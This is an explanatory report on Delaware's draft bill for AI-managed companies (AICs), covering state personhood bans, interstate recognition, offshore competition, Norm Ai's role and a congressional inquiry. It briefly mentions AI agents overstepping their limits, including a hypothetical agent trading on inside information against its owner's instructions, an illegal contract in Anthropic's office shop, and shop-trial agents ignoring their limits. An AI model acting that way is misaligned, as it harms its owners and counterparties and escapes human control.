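The practical reason is a fair objection to the AIC, because its owner could say that the software made the decision. But the ban would not change limited liability. An Ohio baker could still form an ordinary LLC, name a cousin as manager, and tell the cousin to approve whatever the software proposed. If the bakery burned down, the injured tenant might collect no more from the LLC than from an AIC.

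The cousin would still be of some use, because a human manager can refuse an illegal instruction, and prosecutors can charge one who follows it. LoPucki described this safeguard in 2018, and it is a stronger argument for Claggett's bill than any help the bill would give with compensation.

Similar bills were pending in other states in May. Claggett hopes enough of them will pass to persuade Congress to ban AI personhood. If the federal ban also covered AI managers, it would probably block Delaware's proposal.

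### What the existing bans forbid

At least three states had already passed shorter bans before the debate about Delaware began:

- Idaho's 2022 law provides that nobody may grant personhood in the state to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements".
- North Dakota changed its general definition of a "person" in 2023 to exclude the same four things.
- Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and in a long list of other things that includes plants, bodies of water and the weather.

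These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals as about software. None of the three laws expressly forbids an AI system from managing a company.

An AIC would therefore have a good argument that these bans do not apply to it, because the legal person is the company, and the AI agent owns nothing and cannot sue. A Utah official who registered an AIC would be recognising a company. The weak point in this argument is a definition in the Delaware House of Representatives draft, which says that "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. The drafters probably wanted only to make other clauses work grammatically, but an opponent could cite the definition as proof that Delaware had made software a person. The drafters could avoid the problem by writing "person or AI agent" where necessary.

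Claggett's bill is a much greater threat to the AIC because of its wording about managers, since having an AI manager is central to an AIC.

### Solum: legal status without guilt

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who wrote a pioneering article on AI personhood three decades ago, thinks the law could recognise AI systems as "limited-purpose legal persons" that could sue, own shares and write cheques. He told NPR that this "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to".

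Personhood in this sense is a set of legal powers, and legislators can grant as many or as few as they find useful. A company, for example, can own a building without having feelings. Solum's position goes further than Delaware's draft, which gives the software none of these powers.

But Solum would not hold today's AI models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities people associate with a moral being. Claggett agrees, but concludes that AI systems should not have even the limited status that Solum thinks possible.

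Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, sees "a hole in the law" if, for example, an owner tells an agent to invest money legally and it trades on inside information anyway. Forrest suggested that courts might have to separate the agent's acts from its user's, as they do when employees break their company's rules. It is less clear what punishing an agent would mean, though NPR's report mentioned compulsory retraining and deletion.

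Prosecutors might charge the AIC instead. American courts can convict a company, normally because an employee committed a crime while working for it. With an AI manager, there may be no employee who intended anything. Delaware's draft presumes that an agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, but this would probably not help prosecutors in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law makes nearly the same presumption about a defendant.

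According to David Gunkel, a professor at Northern Illinois University, some European scholars have looked for a model in Roman slave law, which treated slaves as both people and things. A Roman master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and the slave's creditors could generally claim only up to the value of that fund. An AIC's capital would work in much the same way. Gunkel is uncomfortable with the comparison, but the Roman practice shows that limiting an owner's liability for a business that somebody else runs is a very old idea.

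### A Delaware AIC tries to sell bread in Ohio

Suppose Ohio passes Claggett's bill and the bakery's AIC wants to sell bread to cafés in Cincinnati. During the test, which is limited to the Delaware market, the Sandbox Committee would probably have to reach an agreement with Ohio's regulators first. The limit to Delaware would disappear once AICs became a permanent kind of company.

The outcome depends on how the bakery sells. If the AIC bakes in Delaware and ships frozen loaves to Ohio, this is interstate trade, which the US Constitution protects from much state interference. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), a Mississippi farmer had refused to deliver cotton to a Tennessee merchant. Mississippi's courts would not hear the merchant's claim because the merchant had not registered in the state. The US Supreme Court ruled that they had to hear it, because the sale was part of interstate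 trade. By the same reasoning, if a Cincinnati café didn't pay for its bread, Ohio probably could not stop the AIC from suing just because the AIC had not registered there.

If the AIC opens a bakery in Cincinnati, it is doing local business, and Ohio has much more control. A company from another state normally has to register first. Registration is usually a formality for a Delaware LLC, but the AIC might not qualify. The Uniform Law Commission's model LLC statute lets a company register as an out-of-state LLC only if it would count as an LLC under local law. An AIC is not called an LLC, and under Claggett's bill its manager could not lawfully hold the job.

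Even if Ohio treated the AIC as an LLC, the model statute could support either side. The AIC could cite the rule that a state may not refuse to register a company merely because the law of the company's home state is different, while Ohio could cite the rule that registration does not allow an outside company to do anything a local LLC may not do. States have adopted the statute with many changes, so the answer would vary by state.

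The AIC's lawyers would then rely on the internal affairs doctrine. Who manages a company is a standard example of an internal affair, and Delaware law allows an AI agent to manage one. Ohio's lawyers would answer that the ban protects outsiders, such as employees and neighbours, and so concerns more than internal affairs. They could compare the ban to a rule that a pharmacy must have a human pharmacist, which no company can escape by incorporating elsewhere.

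Ohio would have the better argument if the ban applied equally to local and outside companies. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of those pigs came from other states. The internal affairs doctrine is also mainly a custom among courts, and a state's legislature can generally override it for business within the state. California, for example, applies some of its own rules on voting and directors to corporations that do most of their business there. In 2005, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply one of those rules to a Delaware corporation. An Ohio judge and a Delaware judge could likewise disagree about whether an AIC had a lawful manager.

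The owner could avoid the dispute at little cost by having the AIC sell its bread to an ordinary LLC, whose human manager would run the shop in Cincinnati. The AI agent might still recommend the prices and opening hours. The ban would then have put a human between the software and the public, as Claggett wants, but that person might not review the agent's recommendations closely.

### Which state's law would decide a claim?

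Section 81-104 of Delaware's draft applies Delaware law to an AIC's contracts unless the contract provides otherwise, and to harm the AIC causes "unless principles governing choice of law require otherwise". Those principles often would, because American courts commonly apply the law of the place where an injury happened. If the AIC's van hit a cyclist in Cincinnati, a court would probably use Ohio law to decide whether the AIC had been careless, but it would use Delaware law to decide whether the AIC's owner had to pay.

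A court in Ohio might not accept the second half. The model LLC statute requires courts to apply the home state's rule on owners' liability, but only for companies that count as LLCs. For an AIC, the judge might have to rely on the courtesy that states generally show each other's companies, and Ohio would have just declared that companies must not have AI managers.

The LLC once had this problem. Wyoming passed the first American LLC statute in 1977, but few founders used it for about a decade, partly because they did not know whether other states would respect the owners' limited liability or how the federal government would tax the company. LLCs became common after the tax authorities settled the tax question in 1988 and other states passed their own statutes. An AIC might likewise be of limited use to a national business until several large states recognised it, however generous Delaware's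 law was.

### Agreements with other regulators

The Sandbox Committee could make agreements with "state, federal or foreign regulators". These could let participants operate in other places and let firms from those places join Delaware's test. If Maryland's food-safety agency agreed to accept Delaware's inspections of the bakery, for example, the AIC could sell to cafés in Baltimore without a second set of inspections. Delaware's officials would also learn how an AIC behaves in a larger market.

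Such agreements would do little in a state with a ban like Claggett's. A regulator can waive only what its legislature lets it waive, so an Ohio agency could not permit an AI manager that an Ohio statute forbade. The committee would probably find partners mainly among states that already favored the idea, and their results might look better than a typical state's.

The power to admit outsiders is harder to understand. Applicants must be Delaware entities, and every participant must form an AIC, but the committee could apparently recognise an entity "authorized to operate in other jurisdictions" as a participant. If Argentina passed its original bill, a company with no shareholders might try to join Delaware's test. It could not own an AIC, because only Delaware entities may. It would have to form a Delaware subsidiary, unless the committee read its power to make agreements as overriding that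 rule. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring recognised outsiders to meet the same conditions on ownership and capital as everyone else.

The draft does not require the General Assembly to approve these agreements. The US Constitution requires the consent of Congress for some agreements a state makes with another state or a foreign government, though routine cooperation between regulators normally does not need it.

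### Would the business move offshore?

Supporters of Delaware's plan, including Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez in *Fortune*, argue that if American states refuse to provide a legal form for AI-run companies, founders will use one abroad. Argentina makes this more plausible than it was a year earlier. The Next Web reported that Milei's government wants to attract AI ventures that would prefer no regulator and no human board, and that it has paired the new type of company with low corporate taxes and a promise not to regulate AI.

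The danger is greatest for businesses that exist only online. An AI agent that sells code can serve a customer in Delaware from a company registered anywhere. If the code contained a virus, the customer might win a lawsuit in Delaware but still have to collect the money in Buenos Aires. An AIC would at least have a registered agent in Delaware, an owner on record and a minimum amount of capital.

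Most other businesses could register abroad but would still have to operate in the United States. A bakery that sells fresh bread in Wilmington needs ovens nearby, wherever it is registered. Similarly, many shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, but the Coast Guard can still inspect and detain those ships when they enter American ports. American states could require a foreign AI-run company to register, carry insurance or name a responsible human before it opened a shop. Banks and payment companies would add their own checks.

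The argument also depends on founders leaving if Delaware turned them away, but most could stay and use an ordinary LLC. Those who left anyway would often be the ones who most wanted to avoid supervision, so an AIC would not have appealed to them. Delaware's draft would keep mainly the founders who want legal certainty and do not mind supervision, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than supporters suggest.

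Argentina's experience is some evidence against the idea that countries will inevitably compete to have the fewest rules. Its government was eager to attract these companies, yet within about three months of sending the bill to Congress it had promised to make somebody responsible for each one. Bullrich said this would help attract businesses by giving them more legal certainty. Another country could still offer an ownerless company, and LoPucki argued that a single willing jurisdiction may be enough.

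The offshore argument justifies a permanent AIC better than it justifies the test Delaware has proposed. Few founders would give up a foreign company that could last indefinitely for a Delaware one that must close within about two years and may not be able to sell to individuals.

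## July to December 2026: the public case, the objections and the congressional inquiry

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) made the state's public case for the AIC in *Fortune* on 14 July 2026, six weeks after the date on the draft bill. Both writers had a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the Sandbox Committee as Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry. Within four months, corporate lawyers had mocked the plan and a congressional committee had asked for documents about it.

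### The argument for a legal identity

The article starts from the 2023 essay by Nay and Gervais, which found nothing in several states' laws that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company alone. Agents can now do business by themselves, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez thought a ban would fail because developers would keep testing its limits. They proposed to "wrap AI in legal form" instead. An agent that acts through a company has a name and an address, so the people it harms know whom to sue and can collect damages from the company's property. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warned that the business would otherwise move offshore.

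The article starts from the premise that an AI agent can already run an LLC. If so, the people it harms already have a company to sue, which weakens the article's case for the bill. The AIC's extra rules are a better argument, but the article mentions the required capital and records only briefly and leaves out the presumption about what the agent knew.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also compared the AIC to three legal forms that people disputed at first and later adopted widely: the modern corporation, the series LLC (which keeps the debts of its separate parts apart) and the public benefit corporation (which pursues a stated public good as well as profit). All three succeeded. A fairer list would include the low-profit LLC, a form for businesses with charitable aims that Vermont introduced in 2008 and that North Carolina adopted but repealed within a few years. None of these forms put software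 in charge, so their history is weak evidence of how an AIC would turn out.

The article's broadest claim is that "democratically determined law is the ultimate source of AI alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Legislators and judges turn the public's values into written rules that an agent could follow. Law is a reasonable source for an agent's instructions, but getting the agent to obey them is a separate problem, as the illegal onion contract in Anthropic's office shop showed. Delaware's draft does not require applicants to show that their agents can recognise an illegal deal.

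### How the article compares with the draft

Much of the article's description is accurate, including its statements that Delaware would not endorse the AICs, that banking would be prohibited, and that participants would have to obey criminal and consumer protection law. Other statements differ from the Delaware House of Representatives draft, usually making the plan sound safer.

| Statement in *Fortune* | What the draft provides |
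|---|---|
| AICs will operate "only within a regulatory sandbox" | The synopsis implies this, but no clause expressly stops other people from forming one |
| The shield is only for participants "that follow the rules" | An owner can break many of the rules and keep the shield |
| Owners lose the shield for fraud, willful lawbreaking or failing to fund the AIC | They can also lose it for business outside the statement of purpose, while a lack of funds does not make them liable automatically |
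| Counterparties know they are dealing with an "autonomous entity" | The required disclosures do not expressly mention that software is in charge |
| Officials can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC | The Sandbox Administrator can also order this without going to court |
| Legislators will have "a full record" of the test | The legislature is not on the list of bodies that may receive participants' records |

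The gap about who may form an AIC could cause trouble. Chapter 81 lets a future member form one by filing a certificate, and the Secretary of State must accept any filing that conforms to state law. A court would probably read this together with Chapter 80, under which the Administrator authorises approved applicants to create AICs. But a founder the committee had refused might file a certificate and argue that Chapter 80 binds only companies in the test. Adding a sentence to the text could prevent this. Chapter 81 also gives an AIC "perpetual duration" unless other state law limits it, which suggests that the drafters were thinking about a permanent law.

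The claim about following the rules is also too strong. If the bakery's owner failed to report a mislabelled loaf to the state, the Administrator could expel the owner and dissolve the AIC, but the shield "applies regardless of the dissolution". A café that lost money would still have to show fraud or another exception to collect from the owner.

The four legislators on the committee could see participants' records but would have to keep them confidential. The other 58 members of the General Assembly would depend on the committee's reports, and the last of these could arrive too late.

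The article also does not mention that the committee could waive state rules for participants, although such waivers are what normally make a programme a regulatory sandbox. A reader told only that consumer protection and criminal law "apply in full" might reasonably assume that every other law did too.

### What Norm Ai sells, and what it does for Delaware

The startup Norm Ai sells AI compliance software, according to The Next Web. Such software checks an agent's actions against the law and its owner's rules. An AIC's owner would have good reason to buy it, because the agent must stay within the operating agreement and the statement of purpose. If AICs became common, Norm Ai would have many more potential customers.

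Accounts of the partnership differ on how large a role Norm Ai has. The *Fortune* article describes the partnership as developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs", which might cover only how companies join and take part in the test. Norm Ai republished the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez on its website, with a note calling it an announcement of the company's partnership with Delaware "proposing the AIC". PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reported that the partnership was developing the initiative itself, in collaboration with the Secretary of State's office.

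The draft bill does not mention Norm Ai or give any private company a role in running the test. The *Fortune* article does not explain whether money changes hands between Norm Ai and the state, what each side has promised, or which other companies are involved. If a written agreement exists, it would answer most of these questions. Delaware residents could request it under the state's Freedom of Information Act, because the draft's exemption for participants' records is not yet law.

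### The conflict-of-interest objection

The Next Web called it a "catch" that Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the programme, had written the proposal with Nay, the founder of the firm building it. Nay has a commercial interest in the programme, while Patibanda-Sanchez has an institutional one because it would give her office new powers and might eventually bring the state new revenue. The Next Web did not suggest that she would profit personally.

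The conflict would matter most when the committee set conditions for the test. If Norm Ai's partnership recommended that every agent work behind a separate compliance system, and the committee made this compulsory, Norm Ai would gain customers through a rule it had helped to write. The rule might still be good, since agents in the shop trials often ignored their own limits, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the committee had chosen it for that reason. They might also get no chance to comment, because the committee could make rules without following the state's usual procedures.

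The draft does not bar Norm Ai or its clients from applying to join the test, and it has no rule of its own on when committee members must step aside. Delaware's general ethics law stops officials from acting on matters in which they have a personal interest, but it would probably not apply to an official who had only worked with a company on policy.

Neither Nay nor Patibanda-Sanchez seems to have answered the objection directly. In their defence, they disclosed Nay's job, the partnership and Patibanda-Sanchez's seat on the committee, and governments often need advice from companies that understand a new technology. The article invited other "companies building agentic systems" to help develop the framework, which could reduce Norm Ai's influence, but it did not invite insurers, consumer groups or the small businesses that might deal with an AIC. Delaware could address much of the objection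 by publishing the agreement, inviting public comment on the framework and promising not to require any particular company's product.

### How corporate lawyers received the plan

Some corporate lawyers were scornful even before the *Fortune* article. On 8 July, Jenkins wrote on TheCorporateCounsel.net, a site for company lawyers, that people might look back on the AIC as the moment the AI craze "jumped the shark", or became ridiculous.

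More serious critics disagreed about what was wrong with the liability shield. Ann Lipton doubted that it would work. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it looked too generous and that its justification was underdeveloped. The draft is unclear enough to support both complaints, because it protects owners from the AIC's debts but also directs them to keep adding money. A firmer shield would answer Lipton but strengthen Baker's objection, so legislators could not easily satisfy both.

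Baker's point about justification is hard to answer because an ordinary LLC already gives owners limited liability. The incentive Zeberkiewicz described to Spotlight Delaware explains why a company might apply for the new shield, but not what the public would get in return. The best answer is probably information about how AI-run companies behave, so the limits on who may see that information are harder to defend.

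These critics and the law professors WHYY interviewed are only a few people, and the lawyers who advise banks and large suppliers may matter more. If those lawyers told clients to avoid contracts with AICs, even a generous statute would be of little use.

### Comer's letter to the governor

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's Democratic governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. Targeted News Service published the letter on 30 October. According to TechSpot, Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and on industry's involvement in the plan, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Delaware had until 9 November to reply.

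Comer argued that the AIC would help human owners escape responsibility when an AI agent acted recklessly or caused harm. He also feared that it would shelter powerful AI companies and their investors, and that hidden interests were using state AI initiatives for anticompetitive regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over the rules meant to govern them. These details come from Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report by the technology site Ars Technica, so the letter's exact wording may differ.

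The claim about owners has some merit, for the reasons law professors had already given. The claim about AI companies is only partly right. The liability shield would help a developer only if the developer owned an AIC, and a developer could already put a risky business into an ordinary LLC.

Norm Ai's role gives Comer a reason to ask about regulatory capture but does not prove his suspicion. The test is voluntary, so rival companies could carry on without joining it. But a waiver could distort competition. If the committee excused the bakery's AIC from an expensive licensing rule, other bakeries in Wilmington would still have to pay to comply. The agency in charge of that rule could veto the waiver, which makes such favouritism harder.

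The documents on industry involvement would be the most useful evidence. Messages from before 2 June could show whether Norm Ai or another company had asked for particular clauses, which Spotlight Delaware could not establish. The safety assessments might be less revealing, because the draft leaves most of the safety work to later applications. But legislators would want to know if Delaware had proposed the shield without first making its own assessment.

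### What authority Congress has over a state bill

A congressional committee can ask for documents, hold hearings and recommend federal laws, but it cannot amend, delay or veto a bill in a state legislature. House rules let the Oversight Committee investigate almost any subject, and it has written to governors before, including a September 2025 letter to Washington's governor and health commissioner.

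Comer's letter was a request, which Meyer could legally ignore, but Comer could follow it with a subpoena, an order to hand over the documents. The US Supreme Court said in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about subpoenas for a president's financial records, that a congressional subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose. Comer's warning about federal legislation would help him show that purpose.

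Enforcing a subpoena against a governor would be slow and uncertain. The House might have to vote to hold Meyer in contempt and then rely on federal prosecutors or a lawsuit. Another House committee subpoenaed Minnesota's governor in 2024 while investigating fraud in a federally funded meals programme. Congress has an obvious interest in how states spend federal money. Meyer's lawyers would probably argue that it has less of an interest in Delaware's draft, which concerns state company law and has not even reached the state legislature.

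Congress could still pass a law to stop AICs, but it would have to word it carefully. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting, because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. By the same reasoning, Congress could not forbid Delaware to pass the bill. It could instead regulate the companies directly, for instance by banning AI agents from managing any company that trades across state lines. Delaware might then have a valid statute that few businesses could use.

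Such a law would have to pass both houses of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium targeted states that wanted stricter rules, so the vote is limited evidence of how senators would respond to a state that wanted looser ones.

### Delaware's answer, and a new committee chair

TechSpot reported on 28 October that Meyer's office had told Ars Technica it was reviewing the letter. Neither a fuller answer nor any documents appear to have become public by early December. Delaware may have replied privately, since committees do not always publish what they receive.

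Delay would help Delaware if it prefers not to reply. The current House's term ends on 3 January 2027, 55 days after the deadline, and any subpoena it had issued would then lapse. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, is expected to replace Comer as chair that month and could repeat the request, narrow it or drop it.

Garcia has less political reason than Comer to embarrass a Democratic governor, but a Democrat who worried about large AI companies could ask the same questions about safety and industry influence. In the minority, Comer could still write letters and propose legislation, but he could no longer issue subpoenas.

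Delaware's legislators have more leverage than either chair because the bill cannot pass without them. They could refuse to vote until they had seen the state's agreement with Norm Ai and any safety assessment. Comer's letter may matter most as a list of things they can ask for.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

According to Quinn, the proposal was still a draft on 19 November and nobody had introduced it. Clark (2026) still treated it as a proposal on 1 December in *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies*, a commentary on the conservative site RedState. No revised text, named sponsor or hearing date appears to have become public. Legislators will probably take it up after the new General Assembly meets on 12 January.

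The bill's annual tax makes it harder to pass, because the state constitution requires a three-fifths vote for taxes and licence fees. The bill needs 25 representatives and 13 senators, rather than the usual 21 and 11. The rule counts all elected members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

This is a serious drawback for a tax that would raise very little during the test. If 100 AICs each paid $1,000, the state would collect $100,000 a year. Legislators could leave the tax out for now and add it if they made AICs permanent. The three-fifths rule might still apply, however, because the bill also creates fees, and a court might count some of them as licence fees.

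Opponents might argue that the draft needs two-thirds of each house, or 28 representatives and 14 senators, which the constitution requires for a general incorporation law. The draft cites only the lower three-fifths rule, consistent with its treatment of the AIC as something other than a corporation. Opponents could say that the AIC is effectively a corporation, but that argument would be hard to win because the AIC so closely resembles an LLC.

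After the 2024 elections, Democrats held 27 seats in Delaware's House and 15 in its Senate. With the same numbers in 2027, they could pass the bill without Republican votes if no more than two Democrats in each house failed to support it.
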